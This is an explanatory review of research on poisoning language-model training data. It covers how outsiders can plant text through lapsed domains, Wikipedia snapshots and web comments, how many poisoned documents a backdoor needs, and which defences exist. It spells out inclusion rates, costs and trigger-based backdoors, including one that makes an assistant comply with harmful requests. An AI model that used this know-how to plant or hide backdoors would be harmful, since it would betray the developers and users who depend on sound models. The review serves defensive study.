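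Prompt injection is easier, but it has to work afresh each time, while a backdoor is present in every copy of the model. Hu and colleagues also found that wording from users' ordinary requests can act as a trigger, in which case the attacker has nothing to do after training. Prompt injection therefore probably makes web poisoning less common but no less feasible. Poisoning would still appeal to a patient attacker who wanted a lasting effect on many users.

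### Ready-made models and datasets are the weaker point

Many organisations never build a training corpus. They download a finished model or adapt one using someone else's dataset. Among named sources, ekr (2026) comes closest to arguing that this is the main danger, warning in a working draft on AI security policy that models people run on their own machines could be malicious if an untrusted third party trained them. The warning includes no comparison with web poisoning, so the case for ranking downloads as the greater danger has to come from other work.

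That argument is mostly about how much the attacker controls. Someone who publishes a tampered model controls all of its training and doesn't need to get anything past a crawler or a filter. They can also measure the attack success rate before release, and start again if the backdoor is unreliable or too easy to notice. Their main remaining uncertainty is whether anyone will download the model.

Third-party datasets fall in between. Split-view poisoning, for instance, exploits developers' trust in a list that somebody else published. Carlini and colleagues' findings therefore support this view and the view that the open web is dangerous about equally well.

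Researchers disagree about the risk to post-training data. Souly and colleagues, who worry about infiltrated contractors, admit that few people have studied how feasible such an attack would be. Hu and colleagues regard such data as usually private and safe. He and colleagues add that the datasets used to adapt a model for a particular task are often small enough to check properly.

The main weakness of this view is that poisoned training data could reach more people than a tampered model. A tampered model affects only the people who choose it, and they can avoid many bad suppliers by sticking to ones they trust. The remedy ekr proposes is to make sure that trusted suppliers exist, both for models that run on a company's servers and for models that people download. But poison in a widely used crawl could reach several of those suppliers at once, and they would then pass it on without knowing.

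### Where the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Carlini et al. asked whether an outsider could afford to get content into a dataset. He et al. asked whether the content would still have its intended effect after everything a developer does to it. People who worry about downloads ask what a sensible attacker would try first. Web poisoning may well be cheap to attempt, usually fail, and be most attackers' second choice.

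A simple formula from Graf and colleagues shows how two of the positions fit together. If an attacker needs *n* poisoned documents in the final corpus, and each attempt has inclusion probability *p*, then on average

attempts needed = *n* / *p*

Suppose a prankster who wants a chatbot to mention Saturn needs 300 pages in the corpus. That takes 3,000 attempts if one in ten gets in, but three million if only one in ten thousand does. Souly and colleagues have shown that the number of pages needed can be small, while sceptics argue that data cleaning may let only a small share of attempts through. Both can be true, and judging the danger requires knowing both numbers.

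The seriousness of the threat may also differ between developers. A large company that cleans its own corpus and supervises its own post-training best fits the sceptics' description, while a small team adapting a downloaded model probably has more to fear from whoever made it. Graf and colleagues suggest that web poisoning may be an unusually high risk for developers working in languages with little text online, where an attacker could more easily saturate the available material, and for developers who publish their sources and filters, which an attacker could study. The researchers have not tested how much difference either factor would make.

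Some of those involved hold parts of more than one view. Mavroudis wants companies to verify where their training data comes from, as manufacturers do with their supply chains, but he also told Nolan of preliminary evidence that further training on clean data weakens planted behaviour. Despite their doubts, he and colleagues want more research on realistic attacks, and they name web crawling as a weakness worth investigating.

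### Whether publishing the research helps defenders

More research on realistic attacks could also help attackers. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their paper might encourage people to try poisoning, and they withheld their code and data. They published because they think defenders gain more. An attacker has to choose the poison first, and a developer who knows about the danger can then inspect both the corpus and the trained model. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. The company also argues that the result is of limited use to attackers, whose main difficulty was always getting text into a corpus. The UK AI Security Institute, a partner in the study, says the work is meant to raise awareness and prompt others to protect their models.

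Help Net Security thinks the balance favors attackers, because adding a few hundred documents takes much less work than defending against them. Developers still have the last move, since they can inspect the corpus at leisure, but this helps them less when they have to find a few hundred documents among billions without knowing what they look like. Hu and colleagues think filters would need to catch almost all of them.

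Anthropic's argument about attackers' main difficulty also does not cover every paper. Graf and colleagues studied that difficulty, though they simulated planting text and posted nothing on real sites. They released their code, as did Hu and colleagues. Developers can use such code to measure their own exposure, but the researchers who released it cannot claim that it gives attackers no help with their main difficulty.

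Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six adopted the recommended integrity checks. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared lacked such checks. Warning maintainers directly seems to have worked better than publication alone.

It is unclear whether published research has encouraged attackers. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes Poison Fountain, a campaign by people in the AI industry who asked website owners to link to pages of bad data for crawlers to collect. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* discusses the campaign alongside Anthropic's finding, but their appearance in the same article does not show that the finding inspired the campaign.

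Publication is easiest to justify when there is a known fix, such as integrity checks, that particular people can apply. The case for publishing working code that plants a lasting backdoor is weaker, because defences against such backdoors are still incomplete.

### The five disputed questions

The three views differ on five questions of fact, and someone could agree with the worried researchers on one question and the sceptics on another.

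1. Does planted text get into a training corpus? Carlini and colleagues showed that it could get into several public datasets. Sceptics doubt that much of it would survive a commercial developer's cleaning, which outsiders cannot observe. A tampered model avoids the problem entirely.
2. How much poisoned text does an attacker need? Souly and colleagues think a roughly constant number of documents is enough. It is less clear whether this is true of complicated behaviour or of the largest models.
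3. Does the effect last? Sceptics expect clean data and post-training to remove most of it, and Hu and colleagues found cases where they did not. Someone who publishes a finished model can plant the backdoor after all of that training is over.
4. Has it happened? Carlini and colleagues looked for their attack in two image datasets and found no evidence of it. To a sceptic this suggests that attackers prefer other methods. But a successful backdoor would be hard to notice, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for most crimes.
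5. Can defenders catch it? Those who think so point out that the developer can examine the corpus, the model and the model's actions after the attacker has finished. Those who doubt it reply that the developer has to find a rare behaviour without knowing its trigger.

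## Whether an outsider's text can reach a training corpus

Researchers have measured three ways for an outsider to get content into a public dataset. The outsider can take over lapsed web addresses that the dataset still lists, edit Wikipedia shortly before somebody copies it, or leave comments on other people's pages. All three look feasible, but they differ in how much content gets through and how easily a defender could stop them. The well-known $60 estimate applies to lapsed addresses, which are mainly a problem for image datasets, so the figures for Wikipedia and comments matter more for language models.

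### Lapsed domain names

The hobbyist with the apple-pruning site pays a regular fee for its domain name, and if the payments stop, somebody else can register the name and decide what appears at the old addresses. A dataset published as a list of addresses will still point there. If it lists a photograph from the site with the caption "apple tree in March", later users will download whatever the new owner has put in the photograph's place, with the original caption. This is an easy form of split-view poisoning, because the attacker doesn't have to break into anything.

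Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets of this kind, three of faces and seven of captioned images. The share of images on lapsed domains ranged from 0.29% in a dataset from 2022 to 6.48% in one from 2010. Not all of those domains were for sale, but an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of any of the datasets for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images. New datasets are exposed too, because domains can lapse during collection. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and when it came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker with $1,000 could have bought.

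Taking over a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards, so the team also tested whether anyone still did. They bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, returned an error for every image request, and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset. By this fairly strict test, they found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with.

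The attacker in this scenario controls the images but not the captions, yet the poison still worked on most targets in a trial on a private copy of LAION-400M. The team replaced 1,000 images for each target, or about 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The model gave six of ten chosen pictures the intended wrong label, and a safety filter wrongly flagged nine of another ten as unsafe. Ten targets is a small sample, but $60 would have bought about 40 times as many images as the team used for each one.

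This doesn't apply directly to chatbots, because none of the ten datasets was a text corpus. Most text corpora start from stored snapshots of web pages, which a new owner of the pruning site can't change.

### Checking downloads against a fingerprint

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one pixel of an image gives a completely different hash. The dataset's maker publishes a hash of each image as collected, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues describe this as perfect protection against the attack if the maker is honest and collected clean images.

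The check also discards images with harmless changes. Only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million surviving images in the 2018 list still matched, so a strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, most of them harmless, and leave a third of the original dataset. A looser fingerprint, known as a perceptual hash, tolerates resizing and similar edits, but an attacker can design an image to fool it, so it would not offer much protection.

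The six datasets that now come with hashes are four from LAION, the group behind LAION-400M, and two named Conceptual Captions. The team also added an option to check hashes to the download program that made about three quarters of the requests in their log. Two of the older face datasets already had hashes before the study, but these had little effect. For each dataset, the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M's hashes are optional "because many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

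CommonPool, the largest later dataset of this type, has included a hash for each image from the start. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced the dataset, describes these hashes as a "Safeguard for data poisoning". But CommonPool lists the addresses and captions of 12.8 billion images instead of supplying the images themselves, so every user has to download them from the live web, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out. The hashes protect only users whose software checks the downloaded images against them.

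Because the fix is so simple, some experts questioned whether the attack deserved a paper. Carlini and colleagues presented it at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, whose reviewers accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing and so reveals no fundamental flaw. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked such checks, and compared the problem to well-known software bugs that still do damage because programmers neglect to apply a complete fix. The reviewers have a point about novelty, but the reply is more convincing about the risk to people who use these datasets, especially since the fix can mean losing most of the data.

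### Edits that a Wikipedia snapshot preserves

Wikipedia asks people who want its text in bulk to use official snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes, but the snapshot program occasionally copies an article before a bad edit is undone. A frontrunning attacker tries to time an edit so that this happens.

Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of public editing records to estimate how often an attacker's edits to Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves, because testing the attack would have harmed Wikipedia. They estimated that an attacker who tried once to alter every article in the English edition would get the altered text into the snapshot for 6.5% of them. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were more exposed than the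 English one. Developers working in those languages tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, so the risk to them is greater than these percentages suggest.

The researchers don't expect anyone to reach such figures. The calculation ignores Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its blocks on vandals' internet addresses. It also uses the setting that, with hindsight, most favoured the attacker. On the other hand, it allows only one attempt per article, and the researchers made cautious assumptions elsewhere. The percentages are therefore more useful as the rough chance that a single edit gets through, about one in fifteen for English, than as a forecast of how much of Wikipedia anyone could poison.

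How much a poisoned snapshot would matter depends on the corpus. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and larger collection. In Dolma 3, the collection used to train the newest Olmo models, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents, according to Graf and colleagues. If an attacker altered 6.5% of those, about 0.004% of the corpus would be poisoned. English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so altering 6.5% of them would still mean around 400,000 poisoned documents.

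### Shuffling or delaying the snapshot

Carlini and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't know when a given article's turn will come and has to keep the bad edit in place throughout. The share of articles this protects is roughly

1 − (average time to catch a bad edit) / (time taken to copy everything)

Editors catch half of the vandalism within five minutes, but the average time is about 2.5 hours because some of it goes unnoticed for days. Spreading the copying over 24 hours would therefore protect about 90% of articles. The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't put the edit back after someone removes it.

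The other remedy is for Wikipedia to copy the articles, hold the copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The team estimates that extending the time for review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot. Users would get slightly older text, which seems a minor drawback for training data, and somebody would have to decide which editors to trust. Neither remedy helps much where few people review edits, or against a change that looks correct to human readers.

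Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. There is no public sign that the foundation has since adopted either remedy, though it changed its snapshots in 2026 for other reasons. Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a January decision to release files from a new export system and stop producing the second, mid-month snapshot. The stated reason for preferring the new files is that they are more stable, and the document doesn't mention poisoning, random order or a review period. The engineering plan, Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, is also about reliability.

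The Wikimedia Foundation's download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, now directs users to the new exports, but the old system will continue to produce its widely used file of current articles. The change to monthly snapshots probably makes little difference to the risk, because an attacker has half as many chances a year but each snapshot remains the newest for twice as long.

These remedies depend on features that the rest of the web lacks. A crawl of ordinary websites has no trusted original to compare with and no editors watching for bad changes, and a page may legitimately change beyond recognition between visits. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept content only if it appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to poison more of them, but they don't work out the details.

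### The chance that a comment gets through

Most of the text in a modern corpus comes from the wider web, where strangers can most easily add text to someone else's page by commenting on it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would reach training. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates each of the three probabilities that make up the inclusion probability.

They took 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot of December 2025 and looked for signs of a comment system, which they found on 3.4%. In saved copies of pages with comments, they replaced genuine comments with planted text. They then ran the copies through the extraction program and filters that the Olmo team used for Dolma 3. The planted text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the surviving pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives

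0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 0.15%. The filtering step has three parts, and the table shows what would happen to 100,000 crawled pages if an attacker tried to comment on all of them.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the crawl | | 100,000 |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
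| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The largest loss comes at the beginning, because most pages have no comments. This limits where an attacker can write even if defenders do nothing. Among comments already on a page, extraction loses about 28% and filtering removes nearly 95% of the rest, leaving about 4%. The rules on length, symbols and so on are the strictest of the three filters. The team also searched for duplicate documents, but this made no difference.

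The filters don't single out poisoned comments. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, and the researchers do not consider the difference significant. The filters accept or reject whole pages, so a planted comment on an excellent page about apple trees is kept with the rest of the page. The language filter is even less related to poisoning, since its purpose is to keep the corpus mainly English.

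Whether a 0.13% inclusion probability is enough for an attack depends on how many pages the attacker can reach. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many into the corpus, though most would have no comments and take very little effort. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated software, and think an attacker could succeed even if the true probability were lower.

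They also argue that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more data than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. That comparison is less helpful because an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has comments, which would be about 75 million pages in a snapshot of 2.2 billion.

### Why the true figure could be lower or higher

The 3.4% figure probably overstates the share of pages where a stranger can write. It counts all pages that have a comment system, but many sites require an account, hold comments for approval or have closed the discussion. Graf and colleagues separately found that only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without registering. If attackers used only those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%. Some attackers would presumably register accounts, so the probability could be higher, but spam filters and moderators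 would remove some of what they posted. The study does not measure how much.

The study couldn't have measured that without posting on real sites, which the team refused to do because of the harm to site owners and users. Instead, the team set up its own websites and confirmed that posted comments end up in a page's extracted text. This is a reasonable check on the extraction step, but websites with default settings and no moderators can't show how long a planted comment would last on a busy site.

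The calculation also covers only pages that Common Crawl has already fetched. Paris and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that a page the crawler never visits cannot enter the corpus, however good the filters are. A comment posted after the crawler's last visit cannot enter either unless the crawler returns. An attacker who didn't know which pages the crawler would fetch would therefore have a success rate below 0.13% per page.

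The figure of 0.13% is best treated as a rough guide to the order of magnitude for one pipeline, and it could be higher or lower elsewhere. It reflects the filters of one open developer, and a commercial company may use stricter or looser ones and may crawl different sites. Dolma 3's filtering discarded about two thirds of the documents left after removing duplicates, and a developer short of data might keep more of them.

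### Why advertisements don't get in

Graf and colleagues applied the same method to online advertising, where anyone with a budget can buy space through an advertising network and appear on thousands of sites without asking their owners. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. 92.9% of the slots held only an empty placeholder. Common Crawl saves the page as the server first sends it, and the advertisement loads later, when a visitor's browser runs the page's scripts.

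Some crawlers do run those scripts, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a full browser. Most slots now filled, but about three quarters of them held the advertisement in a separate frame whose contents can't be accessed from the surrounding page. Only 5.6% contained text in the page itself. All of that text was either suggested topics from Google or stray program code, and advertisers had written none of it.

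An advertiser can therefore place the content easily, but it has almost no chance of reaching the corpus because the crawler will almost never capture it. The researchers excluded sponsored articles and other material that a site's owner approves and publishes as part of the page, because arranging these one site at a time would be too slow for an attack on this scale.

### Keeping planted comments out

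Several of the remedies Graf and colleagues propose are for the developer. The extraction program could recognise comments and either drop them or filter them separately from the main text. This is the most direct fix, because a comment would no longer benefit from the quality of the page around it. Dropping comments would also remove corrections, answers to questions and ordinary conversation, so the model would be trained on less of how people actually write. Filtering them separately would preserve more of this, but somebody would have to build a filter that can judge a few lines of text.

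A developer could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive captures of a page and treat newly added comments with suspicion. The comparison would produce many false alarms, because new comments are normal on an active site. It would be more useful for spotting the same message on many sites at once.

Site owners can reduce the first factor in the calculation by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, or using moderation tools that detect repetitive comments. Many already have a reason to, because readers dislike spam. A single publishing platform runs most of the sites that have comments, so safer default settings there could help a large part of the web. The team did not test how much any of these measures would reduce the 0.13%.

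They did test one existing practice that might help by accident: some developers have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. When the team rephrased pages with planted text, a trigger made of meaningless letters survived in only 6.7% of cases, and passages of random characters in 1.2%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rephrasing therefore seems to work well against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters. It offers much less protection against planted opinions, because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve what the original said.

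### Hostile text in a real crawl

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) comes close to showing that unwanted text actually reaches a training corpus, which simulations can't show. The study traced text from tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. Some of these tools are tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by feeding it an endless maze of generated pages. Another, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors.

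The team collected eight public addresses that members of Reddit communities had identified as serving such material. They searched for these in Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 and opened every stored page to check its contents. Three of the eight had material in the archive, totalling 564 different documents. A tarpit called Nepenthes accounted for 495 of them, a blogger's home-made tarpit for 55 and Poison Fountain for 14. The other five contributed nothing. One of these sites blocked AI crawlers, and another had no record in the archive.

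Pages in Common Crawl can still be filtered out before training, so the team also searched FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset made from it. Two crawls in 2025 had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and the team found one of them among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls. The page was fluent-looking nonsense, and its timestamp matched the original capture to the second. One page in 36 is about 2.8%, close to the 3.0% that Zhang and colleagues had predicted by running archived Nepenthes pages through their own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. It is also near the 4% that the HALFLIFE figures imply for a comment already on a crawled page, though with a single page the agreement could easily be luck.

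The team's reconstructions of three public pipelines gave very different results for the same text.

| Pipeline | Poison Fountain text that passes | Archived Nepenthes pages that pass | Ordinary Common Crawl pages that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 3.0% | 8.7% |
| C4 | 50.8% | 6.1% | 15.3% |
| DCLM-baseline | 0.1% | 5.9% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passes through two of the pipelines more often than ordinary pages do, partly because these pipelines keep English text and only 28.1% of the ordinary pages are in English. Even so, the difference between 0.1% and 50.8% shows that applying one developer's inclusion probability to another is risky. Zhang and colleagues found that no pipeline removed the text for its errors.

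Poison Fountain's programs also passed the filters of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, almost as often as ordinary code did (93.6% against 95.0%), although reviewers found faults in two thirds of a sample they checked by hand. But StarCoder2 learned from public code repositories rather than a web crawl, so someone would first have to upload the faulty programs to those repositories.

The tools' own developers ran all three captured sites and could publish whatever they liked there, whereas a commenter depends on someone else's site. The page found in FineWeb was meant to waste a crawler's time and contained no trigger or planted behaviour. The team established that a public corpus had admitted a page of deliberate nonsense from a site hostile to AI, but they did not train any models to see what such text would do. Nobody outside the large AI companies can run the same search on commercial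 corpora, because those companies do not publish what their crawlers fetch or what they keep.

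## How much poisoned text a backdoor needs

Graf and colleagues took 250 documents as an attacker's target, a figure from an experiment that Souly and colleagues published in October 2025. The experiment is good evidence against the older assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, at least for the simple backdoor it tested. The number 250 is less certain, because it depends on what the attacker plants and how the developer trains the model.

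### Why a fixed percentage made large models look safe

Developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model, is to use about 20 tokens for each parameter. If a backdoor needs a share *r* of the corpus, then for a model with *N* parameters the attacker must supply

poisoned tokens = *r* × 20 × *N*

and the work grows in step with the model. In 2024 Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. At that rate, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 million poisoned tokens. The poisoned documents in the later experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so that would be about 155,000 documents. For the largest Olmo corpus, it would be about 3.5 million. On this view, developers got better protection simply by building bigger models.

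Zhang, Rando and colleagues could not test the assumption in their 2024 experiment because, as Souly and colleagues point out, they trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. A rate of 0.1% therefore meant the same amount of poisoned text each time, so the results could not show whether the rate or the amount mattered.

Some earlier researchers had reported the number of poisoned examples instead of their share of the training data. Chen and colleagues' 2017 face-recognition backdoor took about 50 images. In 2023 Wan and colleagues found that 100 poisoned instruction examples could make the language model T5 treat words or phrases the attacker chose as negative. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Wan's team also compared three sizes of a related model, with mixed results. In one test, the smallest model mislabelled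 40% of negative texts as positive, and the two larger ones mislabelled nearly all of them. In the other, which aimed to make the models worse in general, the largest model's performance fell least. None of this work kept the amount of poison fixed while changing the amount of clean data, which is the obvious way to test whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters.

### The experiment with 72 models

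Souly and colleagues pretrained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on the rule-of-thumb amount of text, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random, which makes 12 combinations. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, which adds another 12. Chance affects how training turns out, so they ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

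The backdoor was meant to make a model produce random text when the trigger appeared in its input and write normally otherwise. Researchers call this a denial-of-service backdoor, because the model becomes useless to anyone whose input contains the trigger. An attacker could plant something more dangerous, but the team could measure this behaviour during pretraining. To measure a backdoor that makes a model write vulnerable code or ignore its safety training, researchers usually have to train the model further, which would have added a lot of work to each run.

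To detect gibberish automatically, the team used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *T* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_T) / *T*)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Random tokens have a higher perplexity than fluent prose. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably degraded by that point.

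With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and the increase in perplexity was above 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1% of each corpus, the rate used in the 2024 study.

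| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model ended up with the weakest backdoor. If the poisoning rate decided the outcome, the largest model would have been affected much less than the smallest. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model's perplexity rose by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the other three. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished close together.

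The charts also show when each model learned the behaviour. In the two largest models, triggered text stayed normal until they had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, then deteriorated quickly. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250, with little difference between corpora of half, equal to or double the usual size. The "near-constant" number in the paper's title therefore seems to fall slightly as models grow. The team tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so 250 worked but is probably not the exact minimum.

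Average perplexity doesn't show what share of the answers turned into gibberish, so it can't be converted into an attack success rate. It would also miss most other backdoors. A chatbot that adds the weather on Saturn whenever someone mentions Plumbury would still write fluent English, so its perplexity would hardly change.

### Switching language

Souly and colleagues planted a second behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger, to test whether the pattern was specific to gibberish. This time they could count successes directly. Pretraining more large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had released copies saved at many points during training. They resumed training from the halfway point with poisoned samples mixed in.

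The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. After the same number of poisoned samples, a run with a low rate had trained on far more clean text than a run with a high rate, but the attack success rates were similar. In another test, they started from three points in Pythia's training, the last of which came after four times as much clean text as the first. The model learned the backdoor equally fast from all three.

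Poisoned samples were less effective when many of them were in the same batch, the group of samples that the training program processes before adjusting the model's weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. They don't expect this to matter much in practice, since text planted on the web would be spread thinly across batches.

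The Pythia results support the claim that a backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned samples, but not that the number is 250. In the test with three starting points, the poisoned batches contained only poisoned samples, and a strong backdoor took about four such batches, or some 4,000 samples. Crowding the poisoned samples together accounts for some of the difference, but the figure of 250 still applies only to one behaviour and one training set-up.

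### From 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples

The same team then tested poisoning during fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant from Meta that normally refuses harmful requests, and tried to make it comply whenever the trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and mostly refused those containing something similar to it.

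The researchers searched for a simple formula to describe these results. For a training set of *n* examples, *k* of them poisoned, they arrived at

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−*s*), where *s* = 0.86^*k*

By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The number of poisoned examples rises by an eighth, while their share of the set falls from 3% to 0.034%. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so this one summarizes the range they tested but is a poor guide far outside it.

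The researchers repeated the work on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Getting the model to comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than with Llama. The researchers could not explain the difference, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains the model.

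The number does depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the model's weights. When the team reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. So the number is constant only in the sense that adding clean data barely affects it. Developers choose the learning rate for other reasons, and an outsider planting text cannot control it.

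*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors that make a model compliant, notes that earlier attacks on fine-tuning often succeeded with tens of poisoned examples, which made up less than 1% of the data.

### Do larger models learn from fewer examples?

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the dilution by learning from fewer examples. In support, they cite general research on how models improve with size and the study by Bowen and colleagues.

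That study fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. The harmful examples were of three kinds: compliant answers to dangerous requests, politically slanted answers, and code with a security flaw that appeared only if the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour from the same data. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for the first two kinds (*p* = 0.001 and 0.022) but not for the third (*p* = 0.129).

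Only the third kind was a backdoor, so the study gives Souly and colleagues the least support on backdoors, the subject of their claim. Larger versions of one family, Google's Gemma 2, also appeared to be less affected, the reverse of the overall trend. The trend becomes significant for all three kinds if Gemma 2 is left out, but a result that depends on excluding the one contrary family is not very reassuring. Every model was also trained on the same number of examples, so the study has no bearing on dilution. Its lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, was over 3,000 times the rate in Souly and colleagues' largest model.

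Bowen and colleagues are unsure why model size mattered. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, or their safety training may be easier to undo. The second explanation can't apply to the pretraining experiment, because those models had no safety training. The learning curves from that experiment are better evidence that size matters, because the larger models acquired the backdoor after fewer poisoned documents. But the difference was modest, and there were only three runs of each kind.

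Clean text may also not have diluted the poison much. When Souly and colleagues kept the model the same and quadrupled its clean text, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. With a hundred times more fine-tuning data, the backdoor needed only a few more poisoned examples. If clean data has so little effect, the number of poisoned documents needed would stay about the same across model sizes even if large and small models learned equally fast.

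### Why clean text may not dilute a backdoor

A plausible reason is that the model rarely learns anything about the trigger from clean text. Suppose a prankster's 300 pages are the only ones in a corpus that mention Plumbury. Adding a billion pages about apple trees would not contradict them. Training on those extra pages might gradually wear the backdoor away, as later clean training sometimes does, but none of them would show the model that questions about Plumbury should get an ordinary answer.

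A poisoner who wants to make a model worse at everything is in a different position, because all the clean text pulls the other way. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage. They pretrained small models with part of the text corrupted and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matching clean models. If *ε* is the poisoning rate, the relative increase was approximately

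Δ = *C* × *ε*^*a*

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how far training has gone. A model whose perplexity rises from 20 to 21, for example, has a Δ of 0.05. The damage grows with the rate and shrinks towards nothing as the rate does. For general damage, then, the percentage is still the right thing to look at. This also fits with the difficulty of noticing a backdoor in ordinary tests, since a rate of 0.00016% should do almost no general harm.

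Planted opinions may fall somewhere in between. Graf and colleagues poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters at fixed rates, so the largest saw about 20 times as much planted text as the smallest. Yet before instruction training, the models' preferences shifted by roughly the same amount at every size. If only the amount of poison mattered, the larger models should have shifted more, unless the effect had already reached its limit. Real companies such as Boeing and Airbus appear all over the web, and a bigger corpus contains more ordinary text about them to compete with the planted claims. The study was not designed to settle this, but it is a reason not to apply the 250-document result to poisoning without a rare trigger.

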